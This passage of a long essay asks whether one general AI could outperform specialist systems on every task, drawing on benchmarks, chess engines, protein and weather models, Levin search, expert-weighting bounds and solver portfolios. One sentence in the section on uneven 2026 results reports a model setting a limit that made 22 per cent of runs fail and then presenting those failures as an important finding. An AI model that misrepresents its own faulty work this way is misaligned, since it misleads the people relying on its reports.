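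The two sets of problems were different, and Google had given its model extra preparation in mathematics, so this wasn't a controlled comparison. Still, general models have continued to improve very quickly. FrontierMath is a collection of difficult problems whose answers a computer can check. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored less than 10 per cent on the hardest group in early 2026, and Claude Fable 5 later scored 88 per cent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 per cent. The model has also helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

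On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published a collection of new mathematical results from an internal model, many with formal proofs that a computer can check. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others. The remaining results are new mathematics, but we can't use them to judge whether the model would outperform a specialised system with equal resources, because no specialised system attempted the same problems under the same conditions.

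Simple specialists also remain hard to beat on energy use. A pocket calculator can multiply two eight-digit numbers using a tiny fraction of the energy that a large language model needs to write out the answer. A model with access to a calculator can get the same result, but it still uses energy to process the question.

### Chess

Chess engines were once the standard example of hand-built specialists. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (2018), Silver, Hubert and colleagues at DeepMind tested AlphaZero against Stockfish, the leading engine. AlphaZero had learned chess by playing against itself, with almost no chess knowledge built in. It won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. But it used four special-purpose chips that Stockfish didn't have, and DeepMind trained a separate network for each of chess, shogi and Go.

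Stockfish's developers then borrowed part of the idea. In 2020 they added a small neural network that runs quickly on ordinary processors, and the best chess player was soon a specialist again. Stockfish is now far stronger than the version that lost the match to the general method.

Language models have done much worse. In August 2025, Kaggle, a Google platform for AI contests, held a chess tournament for eight general models that couldn't use an engine. OpenAI's o3 won all four games of the final, but the world's top-ranked player, Magnus Carlsen, put its strength at about 1,200 rating points, the level of a casual player. Stockfish's rating is above 3,600 on the lists that rank engines. If the two scales matched, o3's expected score against Stockfish would be

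1 / (1 + 10^(2400/400)),

or about one point in a million games.

General models may have improved a great deal at chess since then. Mantell and Stewart report in *The Epoch Brief* for October 2026 that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90 per cent of runs at its basic difficulty. But a general model without tools has a serious handicap if energy or time is limited, because a large language model does billions of calculations to produce each word, while Stockfish can examine millions of positions per second on a good home computer. A model that is allowed to run programs can avoid this handicap by running Stockfish, and will then play equally well.

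### Proteins and weather

AlphaFold became the leader in protein folding by using information particular to proteins. When two parts of a protein touch, a mutation in one often needs a matching mutation in the other. AlphaFold therefore compares a protein with its relatives in other species and looks for parts that have changed together. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that in a blind contest, AlphaFold's median error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method.

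Researchers at Meta later tried a more generic approach in *Evolutionary-scale prediction of atomic-level protein structure with a language model* (2023). They trained a transformer to fill in missing parts of protein sequences, as a language model fills in missing words, and then used it to predict structures. It was much faster than AlphaFold because it didn't have to search for related proteins. But on the proteins from the blind contest, it scored 0.68 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, compared with AlphaFold's 0.85.

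But a broader system is sometimes better. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) extended AlphaFold to DNA, drugs and other molecules in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*. The new system was more accurate than tools built only to predict how drugs attach to proteins, and than tools built only for proteins with DNA or RNA. This is good evidence that breadth can help when the tasks involve the same physics, though AlphaFold 3 is a specialist compared with a model that can also write a legal contract.

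In *The Epoch Brief* for November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report that biology papers acknowledge language models almost as often as specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold. This measures popularity, not accuracy. Biologists use language models to read the literature, write and program, none of which AlphaFold can do.

In weather forecasting, too, the better of two specialist systems was not better on every measure. In *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (2023), Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues compared GraphCast, a neural network, with the leading European physics simulation. GraphCast was more accurate on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures, which covered different variables, heights and forecast times. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip.

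*A foundation model for the Earth system* (2025), by Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues, describes a broader model called Aurora. They trained it on more than a million hours of varied atmospheric data, then tuned copies for air pollution, ocean waves, tropical cyclones and detailed weather. Aurora outperformed the forecasts that official agencies were using in all four areas. The general training improved the copies, although each was tuned for only one of these areas.

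Language models are poorly suited to forecasting the weather directly. GraphCast represents the atmosphere at one moment with about 236 million numbers, far more than a typical language model can process at once. A general AI could run a weather model, or perhaps build one, but the forecast would come from a specialised program.

### Does training on many tasks help or hurt?

Robotics research has directly tested whether shared training helps. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023) pooled a group of laboratories' recordings of different robots doing different tasks, trained a small network on them, and tested it in several of the laboratories. In laboratories with little data of their own, the shared network succeeded about 50 per cent more often, on average, than the method each laboratory had developed for its robot. Where a laboratory had plenty of data, the shared network did worse than the same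 network trained only on that laboratory's recordings. A far larger network, with 55 billion parameters, removed most or all of that disadvantage.

Experiments with languages had given a similar result. In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2020), Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues trained a network of fixed size on more and more languages and tested whether it could judge if one sentence followed from another. Adding a few languages helped with languages that had little training text. But as the number rose from 7 to 100, average accuracy fell from 71.8 to 67.7 per cent. Making the network larger recovered much of the loss.

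*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) estimated that doubling the number of languages a model covers, without making it worse at any of them, takes about 1.18 times as many parameters and 1.66 times as much data. If languages had nothing in common, it would take twice as much data. Each language therefore needs only 83 per cent as much text of its own as before, because the model also learns from text in the others. But the model still has to grow, so adding languages under a fixed memory budget worsens its performance.

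Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied mixtures of text, speech, images and other data in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*. They describe a mixed model's error with a formula that, leaving out a further term for the amount of data, is

mixed error = average error of two separate models − C + A / N^α,

where N is the number of parameters in each model. C is the benefit of learning from both kinds of data, and A / N^α is the harm from making them share one network. The benefit stays the same as the model grows, but the harm shrinks.

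For example, suppose C is 0.1, A is 1,000 and α is one half. With a million parameters, the harm is 1, so separate models are much better. With 100 million, it is 0.1, and the two approaches tie. With 10 billion, it is 0.01, and the mixed model is better. The real numbers depend on which kinds of data are mixed. Aghajanyan and colleagues used their formula to choose the size of a model for speech and text. The resulting 30-billion-parameter model outperformed the separate models.

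These experiments suggest that a large enough generalist can avoid most interference between tasks, which supports the optimists' view. Today's leading models are probably much larger than any network in these experiments. But a copy of the generalist trained further on one task, as o1-ioi was, would probably be a stronger rival than a specialist trained from scratch.

### Does AI ability have one dimension?

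If learning one task usually helps with others, models that are good at one task should tend to be good at others too. Researchers can test this by looking for a general factor in models' scores, like the one found in people's test scores.

In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023), Ilić found that a single factor explained 85 per cent of the variance in test scores across more than a thousand language models. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that one factor explained about 80 per cent and three together explained about 97 per cent. In people, a single factor explains only about 40 per cent. However, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023) concluded from 29 models that three separate abilities (reasoning, comprehension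 and basic language modelling) fitted the scores better than one.

In 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published Burnham's analysis *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. It describes one main dimension of general ability in benchmark scores and a smaller second dimension. Anthropic's Claude models stood out on the second because they were relatively good at tasks that involve many actions and relatively weak at mathematics and images.

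Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* uses the main dimension to rank models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D, and

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a says how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous best. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, describes a change that shows how certain such rankings are. Bogaart and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra has a 99 per cent chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but only a 72 per cent chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

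The formula assumes that ability has one dimension. If it were exactly right, the model with the highest C would have the highest expected score on every benchmark. The index is a useful summary, but being able to calculate it doesn't prove that the assumption holds.

A strong factor might mean less than it seems to for several other reasons. Samples often include models of very different ages and sizes. If we tested children aged 5 to 15 on spelling, arithmetic and the long jump, the older ones would do better at all three, even if those abilities were unrelated among children of the same age. Burnham also asks whether skills carry over from one benchmark to another or whether developers simply work on all the benchmarks at once. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that any way of weighting tasks to produce a single score has an alternative that is about as plausible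 and gives a very different result.

### Uneven results in 2026

Models with similar overall scores can rank differently from one subject to another. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Epoch AI also calculated separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering, which Lee compares in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164 and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it trailed in software engineering by 164 to 167.

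Another group found a similar weakness in a later version. The research firm SemiAnalysis runs GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design. The best model scored only 12 per cent when the benchmark came out (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, *GDPx*, 2026). *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but calls it bad at software engineering. The two groups used different tests, so the weakness probably doesn't come from the design of either one.

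Epoch AI has also given models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October round, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each met an average of 65 per cent of the requirements. The models were better at well-defined tasks such as coding than at tasks requiring judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

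Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent in the next round, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index. None of the six models reached the employee standard on any task.

A single dimension can't easily explain a 17-point gap. If a were 0.1, scores of 65 and 82 per cent would require a difference of about nine points on the index, but the models roughly tied. Part of the gap could be chance, because the October round had only 11 tasks and people graded the work by hand. But the gap fits the other evidence that each company's models have their own strengths.

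OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents, AI models that carry out tasks by themselves, finish various kinds of work in the company's own research without help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models for users. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. The Rundown AI points out that researchers may also have become better at choosing which tasks to delegate.

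A range from 25 to 79 per cent is consistent with a single dimension, because one kind of work may be harder than the other for every model. If a model has a capability of 170 and a is again 0.1, the formula predicts 79 per cent on a task with a difficulty of 157 and 25 per cent on one with a difficulty of 181. To show that there is more than one dimension, OpenAI would need a second model that did relatively better at the work its agents found hard.

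The same caution applies to the contrast between models' results in mathematics and freelance work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* tests models on paid projects such as architecture, animation and web design, and counts a project as a success if the result is at least as good as a professional's. Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8 per cent and GPT-5.5 on 6.3 per cent. On the hardest FrontierMath problems, Fable 5 scored 88 per cent and GPT-5.5 about 75. Unlike most people, both models are far better at the mathematics than at the freelance projects. But a single dimension of ability is enough to explain these results, because Fable 5 leads in both.

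### Why a general factor doesn't produce one winner

Different models can be best at different tasks even when a general factor explains most of the variation in scores. Suppose a model's score on each task is the sum of its general ability and a separate adjustment for that task, and that both follow a bell curve across models. If the general ability has a standard deviation of 2 and the adjustments have a standard deviation of 1, the general factor explains 80 per cent of the variance.

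A model with 2 points more general ability than another has about a 92 per cent chance of beating it on any particular task. Over 50 tasks, the stronger model would lose about four on average, and its chance of winning all 50 is less than 2 per cent. If two models have the same general ability, each would win about half the tasks on average.

Leading models usually differ much less in general ability than the models in a large sample. If their general ability had a standard deviation of 0.5, and the adjustments stayed the same size, the general factor would explain 20 per cent of the variance among them. So the choice of a leading model for a particular job can depend mostly on its specific strengths, even though general ability explains most of the difference between a new model and one from three years ago.

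The optimists could reply that the adjustments may shrink as models improve. When the leaders all score close to 100 per cent on a benchmark, the gaps between them are small, and no specialist can beat a general model that reaches the highest possible score. GPT-6 Astra is close to that score on FrontierMath but much further from it on ordinary computer tasks, where OpenAI reports 72.6 per cent at about 40 minutes per task.

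Specialists also rarely appear in the data researchers use to calculate a general factor. Stockfish can't answer questions about law and AlphaFold can't write a web page, so nobody enters them in tests for language models. If someone added Stockfish to a sample of a thousand models, with a score of zero on everything except chess, the general factor would explain nearly as much of the variance as before. But Stockfish would probably beat every language model that played chess without tools.

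## Whether a system made of specialists counts as one AI

A language model that can run Stockfish doesn't need to be good at chess itself. Optimists can make the same argument about any specialist that beats a general system. The general system could contain the specialist, call it or write it, so it would never have to lose by much.

The forum post *No free lunch theorem is irrelevant* concedes that, for any general algorithm and any one problem, someone could probably use the same resources to build a better algorithm for that problem. But it argues that the difference may be tiny, and that someone with a larger budget could collect all the specialised algorithms into a single system. Further specialising would then bring smaller and smaller gains, because accuracy at a task such as arithmetic cannot exceed 100 per cent.

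A commenter pointed out that a chess program can store a table of good opening moves that someone worked out beforehand. A general system that knew the rules could do the same work and then play equally well, but no system can store such tables for every possible game. Another comment described this preparation as just one more resource. The argument therefore depends on the resources needed to store, find and run the specialists, and computer scientists have proved several results about those requirements.

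### Running every program at once

If nobody knows which of two methods solves a problem faster, a computer can alternate between them, one step at a time, and stop when either finishes. This takes at most twice as long as the faster method alone, so if one needs a second and the other a year, alternating takes two seconds. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a non-technical guide, notes that a factor of 2 is often minor compared with the difference between the two methods.

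Leonid Levin extended this idea to all possible programs in 1973. There are infinitely many of them, so they can't have equal shares of the computer's time. Levin search gives a program that is l bits long a share of 2^(−l), so a 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 of the time and an 11-bit program half as much. When any program produces an answer, the search checks it and stops if it is right. If some program of length l would solve the problem in t steps, including the check, Levin search needs at most

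2^l × t

steps. The factor 2^l depends on the program but not on the size of the problem. Levin search therefore matches the fastest program up to a constant factor, even if nobody has discovered that program.

An ordinary computer can get nearly the same result by working in rounds. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) describes a version in which a round with a budget of 8 gives each one-bit program four steps, each two-bit program two and each three-bit program one. The next round doubles the budget and starts again. This raises the constant from 2^l to 2^(l+1).

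Levin search works only when answers are easy to check. It can look for the factors of a number, because multiplying them together shows whether they are right. It can also look for an assignment that satisfies a logical formula, but it can't show in this way that none exists.

The larger difficulty is the constant. The table shows the limit on Levin search's running time when the right program would take one second.

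| Length of the right program | Limit for Levin search |
|---|---|
| 10 bits | 17 minutes |
| 20 bits | 12 days |
| 50 bits | 36 million years |
| 100 bits | about 4 × 10²² years |

A hundred bits is only about a dozen characters of text, and practical solvers are far longer than that.

Despite such numbers, Levin (2022) doubts that the constants have to be enormous in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*. Human brains evolved for jumping in trees, yet people have proved Fermat's last theorem, so they may have an efficient and fairly universal way of guessing. Every wasted bit in an idea's description doubles the search time, so useful ideas would need very short descriptions in the brain's language. Levin suspects that they do, because people largely agree about what is neat and what is cumbersome, but calls this "just a feeling".

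Levin also poses the open question of whether every algorithm for the hardest search problems of this kind can be made ten times faster on some infinite set of cases. If not, there is a general searcher that no specialist can beat by a factor of ten, except on a finite number of cases. That would strongly support the optimists, although a specialist could still be nine times faster.

Fermat's last theorem is weaker evidence than it seems, because the proof took about 350 years and drew on the work of many people. A language that makes useful ideas short already contains a lot of knowledge about which ideas are useful. Trained AI models have acquired such knowledge. If a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of writing the right program on each attempt, it needs about 1,000 attempts on average, as if the program were only 10 bits long. OpenAI's o1-ioi used roughly this method in its programming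 contest. Training can therefore make the constant manageable, but only for the kinds of program the model has learned to write.

Engineers can also shorten the search by limiting it to a small set of programs. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes such methods as very practical, with only small slowdowns. The guarantee then no longer covers programs outside the set.

### Reducing the factor to five

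Marcus Hutter, who proposed the measure of universal intelligence with Legg, found an algorithm that replaces Levin's huge factor with 5. He first described it in *An effective Procedure for Speeding up Algorithms* in 2001. The algorithm needs an exact specification of the problem, such as a slow program that solves it, and divides the computer's time among three processes.

One process uses 10 per cent of the time to search all possible proofs for ones showing that a program solves the problem correctly and within a time limit that depends on the input. A second process, also with 10 per cent, calculates these limits for the current input and records which program has the lowest. A third uses the remaining 80 per cent to run that program for 1 step, then 2, then 4 and so on, switching between runs if a program with a lower limit has been found.

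Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, proves that the total time is at most

5 × t(x) + d × (the time needed to calculate t(x)) + c,

where d and c depend on p but not on the input. The doubling runs can waste up to a factor of 4, and having only 80 per cent of the time adds a factor of 1.25, which together make 5.

Hutter's example is multiplying two square tables of numbers, each with n rows. The standard method takes about 2n³ steps, and a cleverer one takes a multiple of n^2.81. Nobody knows whether any method takes only a multiple of n² log n. If one does, and someone could prove that it stays within that limit, Hutter's algorithm would take at most five times as long for large enough n.

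The constant c is the time needed to find the proof, and it is even larger than Levin's factor. For a proof of L bits, it is roughly 40 × 2^(L+1) steps, times a term that grows with L². Finding a proof of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, would take more than 10³⁰⁰ steps. Seth Lloyd estimates that the observable universe can have performed only about 10¹²⁰ operations since it began. The constant d also grows exponentially with the lengths of the program and its time limit. It matters most when no limit is quick to calculate, because the factor can then rise from 5 to 5 + d.

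In principle, the computer has to find the proof only once. If it saves its progress, later problems of the same kind need only the smaller overhead, much as an AI model takes a lot of computation to train but less to use afterwards. Hutter suggests that better theorem provers could reduce the constants. Today's AI models can write programs and computer-checked proofs, so they could look for fast, provably correct programs without trying every possible proof. But they might miss the fastest one, which Hutter's method would eventually find.

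Hutter also says the theorem doesn't help with poorly specified problems. Nobody can write an exact specification of a funny story or a good legal argument, so no proof can show that a program always produces one.

### Problems with no fastest program

The requirement for proofs is essential, because some problems have no fastest program. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that for some computable functions, every program can be replaced by one that is faster on all but finitely many inputs. The speedup can be as large as one likes. For some functions, whenever a program takes 2^1,000 steps on a large input, another program takes at most 1,000. That program can also be replaced by a much faster one, and so on without end.

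If systems are scored on speed, no system, whether generalist, specialist or composite, can be best at such a function. Hutter's algorithm avoids this problem because it is compared only with programs that have the necessary proofs.

Blum's theorem is a strong objection to the idea of a system that is fastest on all computable problems, but a weak one if the system only has to handle problems found on Earth. The functions in the proof are artificial, and a rival might be faster only on inputs too large ever to occur. The faster programs also keep getting longer, so a limit on memory would end the sequence of improvements.

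### Following the best predictors

Composites have a much better guarantee in prediction, where they can learn from each round which of their parts are doing well. Suppose N specialists, which this branch of mathematics calls "experts", each make a prediction in every round. Each prediction has an error between 0 and 1. The composite gives all the experts the same weight at first and predicts the weighted average of their answers. After each round, it multiplies an expert's weight by

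e^(−η × error),

where η controls how quickly it reacts. With the best fixed η, its average error over T rounds exceeds that of the best expert by at most

√(ln N / 2T).

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi give this result in a 2006 textbook, and *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates it. With 100 experts and 10,000 rounds, the limit is about 1.5 percentage points, and it rises to only 2.6 points with a million experts. With 100 experts, η is about 0.06, so an expert whose total error is 20 higher than the leader's has about 30 per cent of the leader's weight, and one whose total error is 100 higher has about 0.2 per cent.

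The best η depends on how many rounds there will be. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (Chernov, 2010) gives a limit for a composite that doesn't know that number and lowers η after each round. In the example, that limit is 2.1 points. Both limits hold for every possible sequence of events, even one designed by an opponent, so neither assumes that the world is simple.

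Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives a related result for predictors that state probabilities and receive a penalty measured in bits. If the composite starts by giving an expert a weight of 1/1,024, its total penalty will never exceed that expert's by more than 10 bits. The bound holds even for an infinite pool. But if the pool contains every computable predictor, no computer can calculate the composite's predictions, so a real composite has to leave some computable predictors out.

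These guarantees compare the composite with the best single expert, which may be much worse than a perfect selector. Suppose one expert is always right about chess and always wrong about proteins, and the other is the reverse. If half the questions are about each subject, each expert is right half the time. The composite is then guaranteed to get only about 50 per cent right, while a perfect selector would get every question right.

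The composite can fix this by keeping separate weights for each subject, if it can tell the subjects apart, but it then has fewer rounds to learn about each one. With 100 experts and 10,000 rounds spread over 100 equally common subjects, each subject gets only about 100 rounds, and the limit rises from 1.5 points to about 15. The composite also has to run all 100 experts in every round, which takes about 100 times as much computing time as running one.

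### Schurz and Wolpert on choosing methods

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz uses these guarantees to answer David Hume's problem of induction, which asks what justifies expecting past patterns to continue. Arguing that this expectation has worked so far doesn't justify it, because that argument assumes that past success is a guide to the future.

*In Search for Optimal Methods* (Schurz, 2023) recommends "meta-induction", which gives more weight to methods with better records, but doesn't claim that induction is bound to succeed. With m available methods and n rounds, the recommended version does worse than the best method by at most 1.77 × √(ln m / n) on average, or about 3.8 percentage points for 100 methods and 10,000 rounds. If clairvoyants could see the future, a meta-inductive system would soon follow their predictions.

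A system that copies the current leader can fail badly. A rival could predict well until the system copies it and then start giving wrong answers. If every rival did this, the system might never be right. A weighted average of the rivals' predictions avoids this because it never relies completely on a rival that has only just taken the lead.

The guarantee covers only methods whose predictions and past results the system has access to. Schurz also stresses that meta-induction needs competent methods to choose from. A system that combines 100 forecasters who all guess at random will do no better than they do.

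Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, accepts the guarantees but not Schurz's solution to Hume's problem. Averaged over all possible sequences of 0s and 1s, meta-induction is right half the time, like every other method. Its advantage appears in direct comparisons with the methods it follows. It can lose slightly to one of them in many possible worlds and beat it by a wide margin in a few. Wolpert also thinks the guarantees are weak for actual science, because scientists compare only a few theories at a time and don't change their choice after every observation.

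In *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, Schurz (2023) objects that Wolpert's average treats all sequences as equally likely, and so gives zero probability to the infinite sequences on which meta-induction has a lasting advantage. Schurz argues that intelligent prediction can succeed only on these sequences, and accepts a small short-run loss in exchange for doing well on them.

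Wolpert and Schurz also disagree about cross-validation. Wolpert shows that under some probability distributions, choosing the method with the worst record beats random guessing, while choosing the one with the best record does not. Schurz answers that a meta-inductive system could add the rule of choosing the worst performer to its pool of methods, and would follow that rule if it kept succeeding.

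This dispute is mainly about what justifies induction. The mathematics both sides accept is more useful for the question of a single best AI. A composite can stay close to the best predictor in its pool, but nothing guarantees that it will do nearly as well as a specialist outside the pool.

### Choosing among 100 million models

A composite can also test many models once and keep the best. Goldblum and colleagues calculate how reliable this is when someone chooses among 100 million models using 20,000 validation examples, which are cases held back from training. One might expect some bad models to look good by luck. But with probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

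test error ≤ validation error + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where N is the number of models and n the number of validation examples. With 99 per cent confidence, this gives a gap of at most 2.4 percentage points. Goldblum and colleagues state that the gap is below 3.4 points, which is the figure one gets by leaving out the 2 in the formula. Either way, it is small, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of models. For only 100 models, the formula gives 1.5 points.

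The chosen model may not be the best one even if its validation and test errors are close, because the best model might have scored poorly by chance on the 20,000 examples. Allowing for this as well, the chosen model's error could be up to about 3.5 points higher than the best model's, with 98 per cent confidence. That is close enough for many purposes, but larger than the gap between leading models in many contests. This limit also applies only if the examples resemble the cases that the model will face later.

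Goldblum and colleagues call the procedure impractical. At one minute per model, training them all one after another would take about 190 years. The calculation shows that choosing from a huge pool needs surprisingly little data, but it can still take a great deal of computing.

### Portfolios of solvers

Engineers have built composites for logical satisfiability since the early 2000s. The best known is SATzilla, a portfolio that estimates how long each solver will take on a formula and runs the one it expects to be fastest. *SATzilla* explains that nobody can determine a solver's exact running time on a formula without running it. The system therefore bases its estimates on features of the formula, such as the number of conditions with only two variables, and on very short trial runs. The 2012 version used 31 solvers and 138 features, according to *Automated Algorithm Selection*.

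Researchers measure how far such a system closes the gap between the single best solver and the perfect selector. In the earlier example, the single best solver took 120 seconds and the perfect selector took 60. A portfolio that took 80 seconds, including the time spent choosing a solver, would close 40 seconds of that 60-second gap, or two-thirds.

In 2011, SATzilla closed between 28 and 90 per cent of the gap, depending on the competition category. On formulas from the 2023 competition, the 2012 version closed 53 per cent and a version rebuilt in 2024 closed 66 per cent. *Revisiting SATZilla Features in 2024* (Shavit and Hoos, 2024) reports that on some recent formulas, the new features closed up to 15 times as much of the gap as the old ones. A selector can't close more than 100 per cent of the gap, so in that case the old features closed at most about 7 per cent. A selector may therefore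 need new features as problems and solvers change.

A composite can also hedge by dividing its time among several solvers. A system called 3S combined this with selection, and on random formulas it closed 57 per cent of the gap between an earlier SATzilla and the perfect selector. Hedging helps when the features don't clearly favour one solver, but time spent on the wrong solver is wasted.

Running a portfolio of solvers in parallel gives faster answers without requiring a choice between them. But 16 processors that run for 100 seconds use 1,600 processor-seconds, so a fair comparison should allow a specialist the same total. *Parallel SMT Solving via Dynamic Partitioning, Core-Guided Pruning, and Backbone Detection* (2026) notes that adding processors to such a portfolio brings diminishing returns, because only the fastest solver determines the result. Dividing the problem into parts can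 work far better if there is a good way to divide it.

A composite sometimes beats the perfect selector. *Non-Contiguous Channel Allocation in Multi-Beam Satellites* (2026) describes a portfolio of methods for assigning radio channels to satellite beams. The methods share their best solution so far, so one can improve on what another has found. The portfolio beat the perfect selector on 5 problems under one way of scoring the solutions and on 7 under another, by up to about 5 per cent. It fell short in three cases.

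A system that perfectly picks the best specialist for each problem can only tie with that specialist. Cooperation therefore matters to the optimists' case, because a system whose parts share solutions can outperform every specialist. But sharing helps only when the parts are working on the same problem, and a chess engine produces nothing useful to a protein model.

### Routers, experts and agents

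Systems that combine several language models face the same problem of choosing which one to use. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to choose between a fast model and a slower one that reasons at length. The router broke down for part of the first day, so the system became worse at choosing between the models, though the models themselves had not changed. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, said the breakdown had made GPT-5 seem much less intelligent.

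Routing is useful when models have different strengths. On Epoch AI's subject indexes, for example, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 in mathematics but trails it in software engineering. A router that sent each question to the leader in its subject would do better overall than either model. Routing by subject is easy because programming tasks and mathematics problems usually look different, but choosing the best model for each individual question is much harder.

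It is also harder to measure, because luck inflates the perfect selector's score, as it does in contests between solvers. If ten models guessed independently on questions with four possible answers, at least one would be right on 94 per cent of the questions, but no real router could get near that score.

Routing mistakes can lower a composite's average score by more than specialisation raises it. Suppose a generalist scores 95 on every task, and a composite contains specialists that score 96 on their own tasks and 50 on any other. If the router picks the right specialist 95 per cent of the time, the composite averages 0.95 × 96 + 0.05 × 50, or 93.7. This is below the generalist's 95, even though every task has a specialist that would score higher than the generalist.

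A mixture-of-experts network does its routing inside one model. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion to process each token (a word or part of a word). Its "experts" are groups of parameters that were trained together, rather than separate specialists. They needn't match human subjects, and "Mixtral of Experts", a paper on an earlier model of this kind, reports no obvious link between the topic of a text and the experts that processed it. Such a network is made of parts, but nobody could take out a chess expert and use it alone.

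AI agents can also write a specialist program when they need one, as the agents that rewrote satisfiability solvers did. Writing a new program is worthwhile only if it saves more than it costs. If an agent uses $1,000 of computing to write a program that saves one cent per problem, the agent must use it on 100,000 problems to recover the cost. For a problem that comes up once, the agent may do better to solve it directly or use an existing program.

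### What should count as one system?

There is no mathematical reason to exclude a system made of specialists from counting as one AI. The no-free-lunch theorems treat any rule that turns data into answers as one algorithm, however many parts it has. Users may not care about the distinction if one system answers all their questions. Excluding composite systems would also be difficult in practice, because mixture-of-experts networks are already partly composite, and an ordinary network may develop specialised parts during training.

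The term "one AI" can be defined too broadly. If someone connected every program in the world to a single search box, the result would contain the best existing program for every task. Calling that one AI would make the optimists' claim nearly true by definition, without showing whether a general learner can replace specialists.

The claim is more substantive when the resource budget is fixed. If memory is limited, a composite has to share it among its specialists, so it can tie with a single-task rival only if the rival's extra memory for that task doesn't improve its score. The composite can easily tie if the score is accuracy and a small program already gets every answer right.

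Choosing a specialist also takes time. If the composite takes two seconds to choose a specialist that then needs one second to solve the problem, it takes three times as long as the specialist alone. If the specialist needs an hour, the delay adds less than 0.1 per cent. Even a composite that always chooses correctly can therefore be much slower than the best system on short problems, while nearly matching it on long ones.

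The budget should also include the work of making the specialists. A system that calls Stockfish benefits from years of work by Stockfish's developers, although the call itself takes little computation. A system that wrote an equally strong engine from the rules of chess would give much more evidence of its own generality, even if the two played identical moves. The difference doesn't matter to a user who only wants to win at chess, but it matters a great deal for predicting whether people will go on building specialists, because a system that depends on other people's specialists gives them a reason to build more.

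## How the claim could be tested

Most existing contests compare generalists with other generalists, or specialists with other specialists. To find out whether one system could be best at every real problem, organisers would have to test a general AI against the strongest specialists anyone can build, under rules both sides accept before seeing the results.

### Drawing the problems

The organisers need a long list of tasks and a way to choose from it at random. An optimist picking the tasks might choose summarising documents and answering questions, while a sceptic might choose Bitcoin mining. A fairer list could come from records of what people and organisations use computers for, or each side could supply half. Whatever the source, the results apply only to tasks like those on the list.

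People listing problems for a test tend to leave out tasks that they can't do themselves. Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, compares this to looking for lost keys only under the street light. Specialised programs can already do some of these tasks, such as recovering a password from the sound of typing or judging from a picture of the retina whether someone smokes. Yampolskiy also quotes LeCun, who says that if a surgeon cut the optic nerve and reconnected its million fibres in a random order, the brain would never learn to see as well as before. A machine might face such a problem with sensors whose arrangement nobody recorded, so the list should include problems that use data from instruments as well as human jobs.

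A long list of tasks can still be narrow. In *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, Hernández-Orallo (2019) warns that a system can get the best average score by specialising in one group of tasks. If 60 of 100 tasks involve programming, a system that programs well will seem good at tasks in general. The organisers can reduce this problem by drawing fields at random first, then tasks within each field.

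### Freezing the generalist

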